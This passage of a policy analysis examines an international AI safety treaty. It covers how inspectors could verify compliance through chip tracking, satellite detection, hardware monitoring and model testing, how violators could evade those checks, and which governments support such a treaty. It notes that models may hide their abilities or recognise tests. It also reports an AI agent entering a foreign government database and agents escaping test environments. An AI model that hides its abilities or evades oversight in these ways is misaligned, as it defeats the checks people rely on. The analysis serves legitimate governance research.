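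The delay mostly affects parts of the Act that a safety treaty doesn't need. It doesn't affect the existing bans or the duties for general-purpose models, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Those duties are the Act's most useful chapter for a treaty, but they have been enforced for only four months, so they have had little testing and are still a fairly weak precedent.

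The EU took about eight months to postpone its deadlines, from the Commission's proposal of the Omnibus in November 2025 to its entry into force. Parties to a treaty could not normally change a deadline that fast. If the standards were late, the parties would either be in breach or have to pretend to comply. Drafters could prevent this by starting each duty a fixed period, such as a year, after the conference of the parties adopts the technical rules that duty depends on.

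## How could compliance be verified and enforced?

A treaty's inspectors would need to find out where the powerful chips are, what they are running, what the resulting models can do, and whether developers have reported serious incidents. They could already check some of this, but not enough to police a limit on training. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) found that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what happens inside data centres, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. The paper deliberately assumed difficult conditions, such as rapid algorithmic progress and training spread over many small sites.

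Some methods work without the host government's consent, a distinction that *Verification methods for international AI agreements* uses to classify them.

| Method | What it can detect | Main weakness | Host state's consent | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips missing from their declared location | Older chips; false records | Needed | Partial sales records, but no worldwide registry |
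| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Small or disguised sites | Not needed for satellites | Usable now for sites above about 10 megawatts (MW) |
| On-site inspection | Missing chips and tampering | Staged sites; too few inspectors | Needed | Usable now |
| Hardware-based reporting | Undeclared work on known chips | Hacked or altered equipment | Needed | Some parts exist; a robust system needs years of work |
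| Model evaluation | Dangerous abilities | Models that hide what they can do | Needed | Usable now, but a pass proves little |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know about | Small, loyal or frightened teams | Helpful | Usable now |

A violator will look for the weakest check, and Baker and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that this check roughly determines the strength of the whole system. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared data centres but only 30% at hidden ones, a careful violator will build a hidden one, so the real chance of detection is about 30%.

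### Why large training runs are visible

Consider a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. According to the draft treaty on the companion website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an H100 chip can perform at most 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations, or about 40% of the maximum. With 10,000 chips, the run takes:

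10²⁵ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days

With 100 chips, training takes a hundred times longer, about eight years, and the model would be obsolete before it was finished. A developer who wants a result soon therefore needs thousands of chips and the electricity and cooling to run them. One H100 uses about as much power as an average home, as Scher (2025) notes in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's treaty work. Ten thousand of them, with their supporting equipment, draw about 10 MW.

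| Training run | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 100 | 0.1 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 1 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 10 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably detect only sites that draw more than about 10 MW. They also compare eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which set a fixed cap on training compute. Two of the caps are at 10²⁷ FLOP, one is at 10²⁵ and MIRI's is at 10²⁴. Breaking a cap of 10²⁷ within a month would take a site that draws a hundred times as much power as the detection limit. MIRI's cap, the strictest, would be the hardest to police because breaking it in the same time would take only about 1 MW, which satellites would probably miss.

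The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis that used a computer program to search satellite images for data centres. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. A site with 10,000 chips can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers normally used for much larger buildings. A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Intelligence agencies may do better than a public study, but they would also have to find sites that governments had deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be hard to hide.

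Electricity records help at the same scale. Data centres draw steady power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories, and a 100-chip site uses no more power than many ordinary businesses. A site with its own generators may not appear in a utility's records.

### Why the method will weaken

Algorithmic progress reduces the number of chips a violator needs. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then in about four years 100 chips could match a training run that now takes 10,000. The parties could lower the cap accordingly, but inspectors would then have to find clusters that fit in a container rather than ones that fill large buildings.

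Distributed training is a more immediate problem. A developer could divide 10,000 chips among a hundred sites, none of which would stand out. The sites would have to keep exchanging updates to the model, so one proposed remedy is to limit the speed of the connections between clusters. Suppose the sites are training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens and exchange updates after every 10 million tokens. At two bytes per parameter, an update is 200 gigabytes. Over a link of 25 gigabits a second, the speed above which MIRI's draft treats separate machines as one cluster, each exchange takes 64 seconds. The million exchanges in the run would take about two years. But if the developer found a way to exchange updates a hundredth as often, they would take about a week. Scher accepts that better distributed training could defeat such limits.

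Computation after the main training run is also hard to police. A cap on training does not cover the computing a model does when it answers. Some further training is also hard to recognise, because it consists largely of having the model attempt tasks and scoring the results, which looks much like ordinary use from outside. Baker and colleagues would therefore have inspectors account for all large-scale computing, including the use of finished models. Even so, they doubt verification could prevent violations indefinitely. They see it as a way to watch the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against abilities that will eventually spread.

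### Tracking the chips

New AI chips are relatively easy to register because few factories make them. Scher estimates that about three factories produce the main processing component, so inspectors could record each component as it leaves. Only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners but identified the sites of only about 15%. They expect further research to trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If one owner had all of these in a single cluster, which is very unlikely, it could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven hours.

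A registry records where chips should be, but inspectors would still have to check that they are there. The United States has the same problem with its export controls, which are meant to keep advanced chips out of China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines tools that the US government could introduce within about a year and that a treaty could later adopt.

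A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by sending a message that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method doesn't work while chips are in transit or in storage, and an owner can disguise a chip's location by manipulating the connection or taking over a server. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends using this method alongside physical inspections, but warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

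A low-technology alternative is to ask owners to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. If a company has secretly moved 5% of its chips, a request for 60 random ones has a 95% chance of including at least one that is missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Under a treaty, companies could send the chips to a local office of the inspectorate, where staff would have to be able to spot a substitute with a copied serial number.

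Congress is considering whether to require location checks on exported chips. A House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and by November it was one of three chip-security bills that might be added to the annual defence bill. The American chip industry's trade association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If the bill passes, treaty negotiators will have evidence from large-scale use, but they would still need servers that China trusted as much as the United States did.

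### Checking what the chips are running

Inspecting a data centre requires no new technology, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can also be deceived. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling equipment to China and replacing it with dummy servers. Prosecutors allege that the dummies carried genuine-looking labels and serial numbers, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm that machines work and to check the identity of the people who show them round.

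Inspections also need to be unpredictable. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, which could give owners time to move incriminating equipment. A treaty should allow visits at random or at very short notice.

Inspectors can confirm on a visit that the chips are present, but they need records from the hardware to learn how the chips were used in the past month. Some AI chips already have a feature called secure boot, which allows them to start only with approved software. That software could keep a signed record of every job. But the state under inspection has physical control of the chips and plenty of time to tamper with them. In 2024 alone, researchers and companies found 55 weaknesses in security technologies of this general kind from Intel and AMD, according to a count by Intel that Baker and colleagues cite.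 If the chips proved too insecure, replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

Separate devices could avoid some of these problems. Sensors would measure the chips' power use, and network taps would record samples of the data passing between chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install such devices after as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside chips would take years to spread. Baker and colleagues are less optimistic about the strongest network taps, which would require changes to the equipment next to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a simpler arrangement that records traffic only where a cluster connects to the outside world. The paper does not address undeclared chips.

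Inspectors could compare the readings with the work the owner declared, but the comparison would have a margin of error. A site with 10,000 chips can perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month. If the readings are accurate only to within 10%, the owner could hide 10²⁴ operations, which is equal to MIRI's cap. The same error would be only 0.1% of a cap of 10²⁷.

Inspectors could check whether a declaration is true by repeating randomly chosen parts of the training run on their own machines and comparing the results. This takes far less computing power than repeating the whole run. But a developer may be able to invent records for a run that never took place, and researchers have not yet found a complete defence against that.

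### Testing models and learning about incidents

A developer could submit a harmless model for testing and use a different one. Inspectors would therefore need hardware records showing that the model in use is the one tested. They would also have to repeat the tests after further training, which can add new abilities.

Even when inspectors test the right model, a failed safety test is much stronger evidence of danger than a passed one is of safety. If a model produces working instructions for a dangerous weapon, inspectors know that it can. If it doesn't, it may lack the ability, it may have recognised the test, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. A treaty can use a failed test to trigger duties such as stronger security, but it shouldn't treat a pass as proof of safety.

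Incidents are even harder to check because there may be nothing to measure. If AI agents attack another company, inspectors can compare the victim's account with the developer's logs. But if agents escape their test environment without damaging anyone else's systems, the developer may have the only evidence. Inspectors could demand the logs, but they would first need a reason to check them.

Employees can report violations. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. If each person who knew about a violation had a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be about 94% with 287 people and 18% with 20. These figures are probably too high for a secret state project, because colleagues influence one another and a government can intimidate them all. The chance of a report would also fall if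 AI systems took over more of the research and fewer people knew about it.

Baker and colleagues suggest financial rewards, anonymous channels and regular private meetings between inspectors and staff, so that a request to talk does not single anyone out. Nine governments have made a small start by promising secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), which they signed on 9 November with nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories were vaguer about incidents, agreeing on the "value" of stronger reporting and on exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration does not provide for inspectors to check either promise.

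### How could inspection protect secrets?

Companies will not show rivals their model weights, and armies will not show them their plans. Vaynman and Volpe regard this as the main obstacle to AI arms control. Harack and colleagues describe a way for inspectors to test secret data without seeing it:

1. When a company trains a model, equipment at its data centre calculates a short code from the training data, software and weights. Nobody can work back from the code to the data, but any later change to the data would produce a different code.
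2. The company gives the code to the inspectors and keeps the data.
3. When the inspectors want to check the run, the company sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both sides helped to build and guard.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the code and run the inspectors' tests. Only a brief result leaves the building, such as "within the limit" or "over the limit".

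The inspectors can keep their test questions secret too, so the company can't train its model to pass the tests. The UK AI Security Institute has already tried part of this, running confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot used confidential computing, a chip feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. But Britain and Anthropic were willing partners, and a system for the United States and China would have to withstand attacks by both governments' intelligence services.

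Several problems remain unsolved. Each side would fear that the other had hidden spying functions in the monitoring equipment. Known methods for fully examining an advanced chip destroy it, so engineers could check only a sample. Someone must also ensure that the secret tests don't extract more information than the treaty allows. The neutral data centre can examine only the work that a state declares, so it can't detect work at hidden sites.

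Military sites pose a further difficulty because even the location and size of their data centres may be secret. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can enter the facilities without seeing the equipment. They also suggest research into data centres built in movable containers, which inspectors could check before the military moved them to a secret location. They expect detailed rules on AI-controlled weapons to remain very hard to verify even after five years of work.

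Researchers from China and Western countries have begun to study these questions together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) say that some of the available methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws on nuclear arms control to argue for doing this technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely. His argument is reasonable, because governments that suddenly want a treaty after an accident won't have five years to do the work then.

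### What happens when inspectors find a violation?

Suppose power readings at a declared data centre indicate a third more computing than its owner reported. The cause could be a secret training run, a faulty sensor or inefficient software. Baker and colleagues recommend that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site and, if necessary, demand closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown of the cluster. The inspectors would also need to know whether the government was involved. A government that quickly reported a company on its territory would probably be innocent, but silence would raise suspicion.

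If a company alone was responsible for a violation, its national regulator could demand documents, impose a fine and block sales, much as the EU's AI Office can. The company has assets that a court can seize, and it can't change the law. A treaty body has no such power over a state, because the government controls the police and the border, can refuse entry to inspectors, and can leave the treaty. Fines therefore belong in national law, and the measures in the table are for governments that fail to apply that law or break the rules themselves.

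| Response | Who could apply it | Against whom it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published finding | The inspectorate or the conference of the parties | A government that doesn't mind the publicity |
| Technical help | The treaty body and other parties | A state that breaks the rules deliberately |
| Loss of treaty benefits | The conference of the parties | A state that doesn't need the benefits |
| Limits on chip exports | States that design or make chips and chipmaking machines | The United States and, increasingly, China |
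| Trade restrictions | Each party, under its own laws | An economy too large to exclude |
| Security Council sanctions | Nine of its fifteen members, if no permanent member objects | The five permanent members and states they protect |

Publishing a finding of non-compliance takes little effort and can worry a country's investors and customers as well as its government. Technical help suits states that want to comply but lack a competent regulator, and it should usually come before any penalty. Neither measure would stop a government that believed a secret training run would give it a decisive advantage.

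The treaty could penalize violators by suspending benefits such as voting rights, research funds and access to other countries' models. Losing these would hurt a state without frontier AI companies much more than the United States or China. The parties should still warn a violator about dangerous incidents, because an uncontained accident in its territory could harm everyone else.

Chip export limits are the most specific sanction, since a state can't train a large model without chips. Only a few governments would need to impose them, mainly those of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. But the limits are slow to take effect, because chips already installed keep working. At an American supercomputing centre, staff had to replace only about 0.45% of their advanced AI chips a year. At that rate, a country cut off from supplies would still have about 98% of its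 chips after five years, although those chips would fall behind newer ones. China also makes its own chips, and CSET considers it indisputable that smugglers are already bringing in American ones. The United States designs most of the leading chips, and its allies would be reluctant to cut it off.

Engineers could make the sanction faster by designing chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new digital licence. Whoever issued the licences could then shut down a violator's data centres remotely, or threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. A state that feared abuse might still prefer to build its own chips, which would weaken the treaty's control over chip supply.

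Wider trade restrictions would affect more of a country's economy, and a certification system like the one Trager and colleagues propose would give other states a reason to join in. World Trade Organization rules limit discrimination between members but contain an exception for essential security interests, which the parties could invoke if the violator complained. The cost is a bigger obstacle. Most countries could stop buying from a small violator, but few could afford to stop trading with the United States or China, and either could retaliate.

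The veto protects the permanent members from Security Council sanctions. The UN Charter requires a country involved in a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully, but not when the Council votes on sanctions. The General Assembly now meets to debate every veto, but it can only recommend a response.

The UN Security Council can be slow to act even when no member uses its veto. The IAEA's board reported Iran's nuclear programme to the Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions in December. In that time, a cluster of 10,000 chips could complete eleven training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP.

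## Which governments would support a treaty?

Most governments that have spoken about AI safety support cooperation, and a smaller group wants to explore a new international institution. Very few have publicly asked for a binding treaty. Singapore has come closest with its idea of a framework convention, and Türkiye's president has called for a common legal framework. The United States rejects global rules. China accepts a role for the UN but has not proposed a safety treaty.

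The table separates the three kinds of support, based on public statements up to 5 December 2026.

| Government | Cooperation on AI safety | New international institution | Binding global treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Suggested one for technical standards | Wants states to consider a framework convention |
| Finland and Norway | Yes | Want to explore one | No clear position |
| France | Yes | Wants a global governance mechanism | Wants common rules under the UN, in an unspecified legal form |
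| Britain | Yes | No clear position | Wants one set of global standards, in an unspecified legal form |
| European Union | Yes | The Commission's president wants to explore one | No clear position |
| United States | Limited, including an incident channel with China | Opposed | Opposed |
| China | Yes, with equal weight on development | Supports talks on one under the UN | Not opposed to UN oversight, but has proposed no treaty |
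| Russia | Yes, between governments and by consensus | No clear position | Wants each state to set its own controls |

### The Security Council meeting

France held the Security Council's presidency in September 2026 and invited ministers to discuss frontier AI on the 23rd. The meeting was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes it easier to obtain expertise that can be used for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

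On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. This is better evidence of a cross-border problem than the attack on Hugging Face, because an American company's agent entered a foreign government's system.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reports, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He said laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons and to work out how to verify what models can do. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he also asked for common standards for testing, misuse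 and loss of control.

Altman's requests would not need a treaty, since governments and companies could set up channels and standards voluntarily. Amodei's would be harder to meet without one, because a government is unlikely to open its companies to foreign verification unless its rivals must do the same. But the companies' support has limits. Both released new models in the week or so after their heads called for a slower pace. Altman said his company had slowed down on its own before and would again.

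The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the early atomic age and urged states to write common rules within the UN, Xinhua reports. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI but said each state should set its own controls. He also wanted any international dialogue to be between governments and to work by consensus, which would give Russia a veto.

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said AI companies were warning "in stark terms" that governments could not leave it to them to prevent a disaster. When Britain chairs the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, he wants to make AI central to its discussions and seek a single set of global safety standards. The G20 is a sensible place to try, because the United States, China, India and the EU are all members. But it issues political declarations, which are not legally binding, and usually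 works by consensus. Britain could use it to agree on the contents of a future treaty, but would still need another forum to make them binding.

### The American objection

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejects international oversight of AI, which he called a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). He said the country was far ahead of China and would stay ahead, and that he would not "stifle growth" of AI, which he described as bigger than the industrial revolution.

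Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the Security Council a more diplomatic version of this position the next day. He said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He accepted that countries should talk to one another, but warned that this dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His position rules out an inspectorate, and probably even a light framework convention, since its conference of the parties would be a new governance structure.

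The Trump administration is less opposed to controlling AI companies itself. Trump has boasted of his government's criminal and regulatory power over them. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Roytburg writes that the administration stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. A treaty that left enforcement to national governments would fit this attitude better than an international agency, though Trump would still have to accept that other countries could ask what his government was doing.

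Kratsios also said that the United States wants its allies and partners to "share in the benefits of this technology". A country that mainly wants access to AI may prefer a supply agreement with Washington to a treaty that Washington opposes.

### China's position

China set out its general position in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023. The document supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI and calls for a testing system based on levels of risk. It also says AI must always remain under human control. But it insists on respect for national sovereignty, opposes exclusive groups of countries, and does not propose a binding safety treaty.

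At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked countries to give development and safety equal weight and to promote open-source models. He warned against forming an "us-vs.-them clique" and forcing other countries to take sides. He also accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony".

The Irish Times also reports that China accepts UN oversight. This makes China easier to bring into treaty talks than the United States, but it would not necessarily accept strict limits. A treaty that restricted the release of powerful model weights would conflict with China's promotion of open-source models. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese data centres, which a government that puts sovereignty first may refuse. China could willingly join a convention on principles and access to technology, and then resist a protocol on inspection.

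### What the United States and China have agreed

President Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, immediately after Trump's speech. The two governments then published almost identical wording on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The American version calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

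The published text does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or name who would take the call. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes the Chinese statement as "light on details". *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that, before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a possible mechanism for incidents that could affect national security. If the channel covers only such incidents, an attack on an ordinary company might not qualify.

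Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

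Without a text, nobody can tell whether Bessent meant every military decision or only the use of force, or whether a human must approve a decision or merely supervise it. A better precedent is the statement the White House published in November 2024, which said that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was also soft law, but it was specific enough for others to quote back to both governments.

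The talks still matter for a treaty because they give the two countries with the most computing power some practice in sharing warnings. Scher and colleagues' gradual route to an agreement starts with a joint declaration and secure channels. The two governments have begun something similar, though neither has said it leads to limits on training.

### What could a treaty do without them?

A treaty without the United States or China would cover only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. If only China joined, that share would rise to about 25%; if only the United States joined, it would rise to about 85%. These shares are based on where the chips are, which can differ from where companies develop frontier models, but American participation clearly matters most.

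A treaty that neither the United States nor China joined could not stop a training run in Texas or Shanghai. It would do little about the race between the two countries, and a strict cap could put its members further behind. Its members could still regulate their own markets and territory, for example by requiring a foreign developer to provide test results before selling a model to their citizens.

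Members could also apply the same rules to every large data centre they host, including those that American companies build. The treaty could require a member to warn the others quickly if a foreign AI agent broke into its systems, so that they could look for the same agent in their own networks. Australia's discovery would have been a good case for such a warning. Members would still depend on the developer for a full explanation, and the treaty would not oblige the developer's home government to make it give one.

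States outside a treaty sometimes follow its rules. The United States never ratified the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but accepts most of its rules on navigation as customary law. Customary law usually takes years of consistent practice to develop, so an AI treaty could not rely on it soon. AI companies might also follow a treaty's testing standards everywhere if they had to meet them in enough countries.

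### The vote on Russia's draft

In late November, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, EconoTimes reports. The draft endorses the UN as a forum for talks on how civilian AI can serve development, and supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

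The governments' reasons had very little to do with frontier safety:

- **The European Union**, for which Ireland spoke, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment. It also objected that the text tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive discussions had begun. This was probably the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact.
- **The United States** said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally.
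- **Cuba** said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating and using AI, and in setting its rules.
- **Mexico** voted in favour, but asked countries to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue.
- **Zambia** abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Russia denied that its draft would duplicate existing work. The Russian news site Vesti reported that Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian diplomat, told reporters the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future without "diktat" from certain countries and corporations.

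The 79 do not necessarily support a safety treaty, and the 57 do not necessarily oppose one. The draft would not start negotiations, prohibit anything or place any duty on a developer. Norway voted against it two months after helping to lead the call for control of frontier models. Russia, which introduced it, had told the Security Council that states should set their own controls.

An AI treaty process might begin without a consensus and still lead to a text that most countries accept, as happened with cybercrime. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, for a Russian resolution that created a committee to draft a cybercrime treaty. The United States and the EU opposed the resolution but took part in the negotiations, and five years later, in December 2024, the Assembly adopted the resulting convention without a vote. The United States did not sign the convention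 when it opened for signature in October 2025.

The full Assembly does not appear to have acted on the AI draft by 5 December. It usually votes on the Second Committee's texts later in the month. Every member state has a seat on the committee, so the Assembly's vote seldom differs much from the committee's. Even if adopted, the resolution would only be a recommendation.

### The Paris Declaration

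Some governments that want stronger safety rules are working outside the UN with companies. The Paris Declaration of 9 November, published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, was signed by leaders from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

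The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating the risks of frontier models, including cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a shared public repository, using a standard format. This would help countries without their own testers, which could use the published results to compare models.

Developers also promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to install ways of shutting models down. The shutdown promise also covers training and internal use, where the EU AI Act has gaps. The promise on outside evaluation is much weaker, because companies will support independent evaluators "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already limits evaluators' access could argue that it need not change.

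Governments recognise in the declaration that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. They do not say who should pay or in which country's courts a victim could sue, so a treaty would have to settle both questions.

The United States, China, Russia, India, Germany and the EU as an institution did not sign. Neither did Google, Meta, xAI or the leading Chinese developers. Two of the most important American developers did sign, although their government did not. Companies may therefore accept international commitments before the US government does, at least voluntary ones.

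The declaration is not a treaty, because nothing in the text suggests that the leaders intended to bind their countries. It has no provisions on ratification, entry into force or withdrawal, and no penalty for breaking a promise. Companies, which normally cannot be parties to a treaty, signed it on the same terms as states.

Three days later, Britain and Norway signed a bilateral statement on AI. They plan to share methods for testing models and to work together on international governance, but they chose not to make the agreement binding. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states explicitly that it creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

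### What the EU and developing countries want

The EU already has binding rules for frontier models, so a treaty based on similar duties would require little change from it and might lead other countries to adopt similar rules. The president of the European Commission signed the call to explore an international institution, and the EU has ratified the Council of Europe's AI treaty. But it opposed both the Russian draft and new treaty talks on telecommunications at the ITU. Its support seems to depend a good deal on who sponsors a process and where it takes place.

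Developing countries tend to ask first for a share in the technology. Khalilur Rahman, the president of the General Assembly, said at the end of the September debate that AI governance must take account of their needs and prevent a new divide, Xinhua reports. Some have also shown concern about safety. Liberia's ambassador warned during the high-level week that "today's hesitation" could become "tomorrow's catastrophe". Kenya and South Africa signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration.

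Some governments' support may depend on money. Zambia complained about the cost of taking part in a meeting, which is tiny compared with the cost of a data centre. The Russian draft passed by a margin of 22 votes, and more than twice that number of countries abstained. If a few million dollars for travel and expert staff could win over some of these countries, a treaty's sponsors should offer it early. Access to computing power and advanced models would cost far more, and the United States and China are best able to provide it.

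The United States and China can compete for the same governments, Washington by offering its partners access to American technology and Beijing by offering open-source models and a new AI organisation focused on development. Supporters of a safety treaty need a comparable offer. The Montreal Protocol's fund is a good model because it paid poorer countries' costs of complying. A similar fund for AI could pay for national regulators and supervised access to models, although rich countries have not promised the money.

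### The two-thirds rule in the US Senate

A US president who wanted a treaty might be unable to get it through the Senate. Under the Constitution, two thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify. That means 67 votes if all 100 senators vote, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a treaty would need support from senators in both parties.

In 1997 a US Senate with a Republican majority approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 under a Democratic president. But in 2012 the UN convention on the rights of disabled people failed by 61 votes to 38, five short of the required two thirds. Opponents argued that it threatened American sovereignty, although its supporters said it would require no change to American law. That argument would be much stronger against an AI treaty with foreign inspectors.

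The Senate can't consider a treaty until the president submits it. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so unless he changes his mind, American ratification is at least two years away.

A US president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds rule by joining an international agreement under existing legal powers. The Obama administration did this in 2013 with the Minamata Convention on mercury, because American law already allowed it to meet the convention's duties. A future president could do the same with a modest AI treaty if Congress had first passed an ordinary law on testing and incident reports. This would work less well for a ban on large training runs, because such a ban goes well beyond current law and Congress would expect to decide on it. An agreement joined this way would also have less political support when the next president took office.

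Public opinion is favourable, at least in general terms. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that about three quarters expected international laws to regulate AI, slightly more than the share who expected their own governments to regulate it. However, it is easier to support international law when nobody mentions inspections, higher costs or the possibility that China will cheat. The survey also ended in January 2025, before the incidents that brought AI to the Security Council.
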